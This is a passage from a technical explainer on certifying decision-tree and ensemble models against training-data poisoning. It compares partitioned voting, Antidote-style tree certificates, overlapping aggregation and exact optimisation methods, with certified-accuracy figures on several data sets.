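The easiest attack targets trees 1, 2 and 3 and requires at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 deletions. The prediction is therefore safe from any four deletions, twice the original budget. The certificates for the other three trees don't affect this bound, because the attacker can avoid those trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove the general rule that the number of deletions a prediction can safely withstand is the sum of the smallest per-tree requirements, for as many votes as the attacker needs, minus one.

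To find how many deletions it takes to change each model's vote, they retrain the model with each record left out in turn. If the prediction stays within the limits each time, changing that vote takes at least two deletions. This check can't cover arbitrary insertions, so the stronger guarantee, like Antidote's, applies only to deletions.

They also let the parts overlap, following *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). This method splits the data into smaller blocks and gives each block to several models. One changed record can then affect several votes, but there are many more votes, and the attacker's changes may overlap wastefully. Finding the exact budget becomes NP-hard, so Hammoudeh and Lowd use an optimisation program with a time limit. For Ames, with each model trained on one twenty-fifth of the data, they certify these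 shares of test predictions:

| Deletions | Votes only | With model costs | With overlap | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
| 8 | 57.4% | 57.5% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| 12 | 11.0% | 23.7% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| 16 | 0 | 11.3% | 0 | 15.3% |

The overlapping versions need 425 models instead of 25.

Without overlap, the model costs help only at the larger budgets in this table. They don't help in the reported Ames results with 125 or 251 models, or in any of the reported results for Austin house prices. In those cases, enough models could change after one deletion each that the attacker didn't need to change the more stable ones. Ridge regression, a more stable linear method, benefits far more. On a data set of diamond prices, its certified share at 105 deletions rises from zero to 54.5%. This suggests that the instability of trees limits what the combination can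 achieve, at least when each model has little data.

Hammoudeh and Lowd write that they know of no general way to efficiently compute how many training-set changes are needed to alter a model's prediction, except for nearest-neighbour models and ensembles. Antidote computes a lower bound on this number for shallow trees, but no published system appears to combine Antidote with voting.

For very small parts, Antidote may not be necessary. With the MNIST digits split into 129 parts, retraining on every possible single deletion requires about 13,000 small trees. Covering every pair of deletions within a part as well brings the total to about 660,000, and the same trees can then be used to check every test image. If all 129 original trees agreed on an image, and deleting any one or two examples from a part never changed its tree's prediction, the certified budget would rise from 64 to 194. Abstract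 interpretation would be more useful with fewer, larger parts.

With more than two classes, an attacker can also move votes from the winner to a third class. Moving a vote to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, while moving it to a third class reduces the lead by one but may take fewer changes to the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* handles this with a method called EnsembleCert, which takes the number of changes needed to switch each model to each class and finds the combination that overturns the vote with the fewest changes. This is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly here. A tree certificate rules out a switch to any other class within a certain number of changes, so that number could serve as a lower bound for every class.

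### When does splitting the data help?

Adding certificates to a vote never weakens its guarantee, but the result may still be worse than that of one model trained on all the data. Suppose a single tree has a certified budget of B, and that this budget shrinks in proportion to the training set. With T parts, each tree has a budget of about B/T. Even if all the trees agree, the attacker has to change only (T + 1)/2 of them, at a cost of about B/T + 1 each. The ensemble's budget is then roughly

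B/2 + T/2

For B = 60 and five parts, the exact figure is 38. The attacker can ignore nearly half the data, and this loss outweighs the gain from voting unless the number of parts is larger than B. (This is a new estimate. Hammoudeh and Lowd make a similar argument for nearest-neighbour models, where splitting roughly halves the guarantee.)

EnsembleCert's results fit this pattern. For wide neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the median certified budget is 219 label flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it falls from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. On the ones and sevens, a single model trained on all the data has a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's is zero. All these models use strong regularisation, a training penalty that makes them less sensitive to individual labels. With weak regularisation, using more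 parts helped. Trees may behave more like the weakly regularised models, given how little the cost calculation helped XGBoost, but nobody appears to have made the comparison for trees.

Voting also has theoretical support. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best possible learner needs about m clean points to classify an input correctly, no method trained on N points can withstand more than about N/m poisoned ones. Voting with that learner would reach this limit up to a constant factor. Even if the conjecture is true, that factor leaves room for losses like the one above.

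### What the guarantees cost

Voting certificates apply only to the voting ensemble. A bank that uses one tree, or an ordinary forest trained on all its data, would have to replace its model to benefit. Antidote can certify an existing tree if the bank's learning algorithm matches the one Antidote analyses.

Replacing the model can also make decisions much harder to explain. A depth-two tree has at most three tests, and an applicant's result depends on two of them. In the Ames experiment with 251 models, each model consists of 250 single-split trees, so a predicted price depends on 62,750 trees.

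Both Antidote and partitioned voting give deterministic guarantees. Methods based on random sampling, like the framework of Rose and Oprea, certify the average prediction over all possible random samples of the training data. Computing that average exactly would take too many models, so users estimate it from a limited number, which gives the certificate a small chance of being wrong. The samples also have to be much smaller than in an ordinary forest. If each tree uses 100 random draws from the 13,007 digits, 64 poisoned images affect about 39% of the samples, compared with practically all of them at full size. In return, Rose and Oprea's certificates can also cover changes to the test input.

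Models trained by gradient descent can also be analysed loosely or exactly. *Abstract Gradient Training* keeps the training algorithm unchanged and bounds all the parameters it could produce, but the bounds can become too wide to prove anything. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes the attacker's changes, every training step and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst attack and the exact guarantee, but so far this has worked only for small linear models, with the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining its bounds with voting, where they would play the same role as the tree certificates above.
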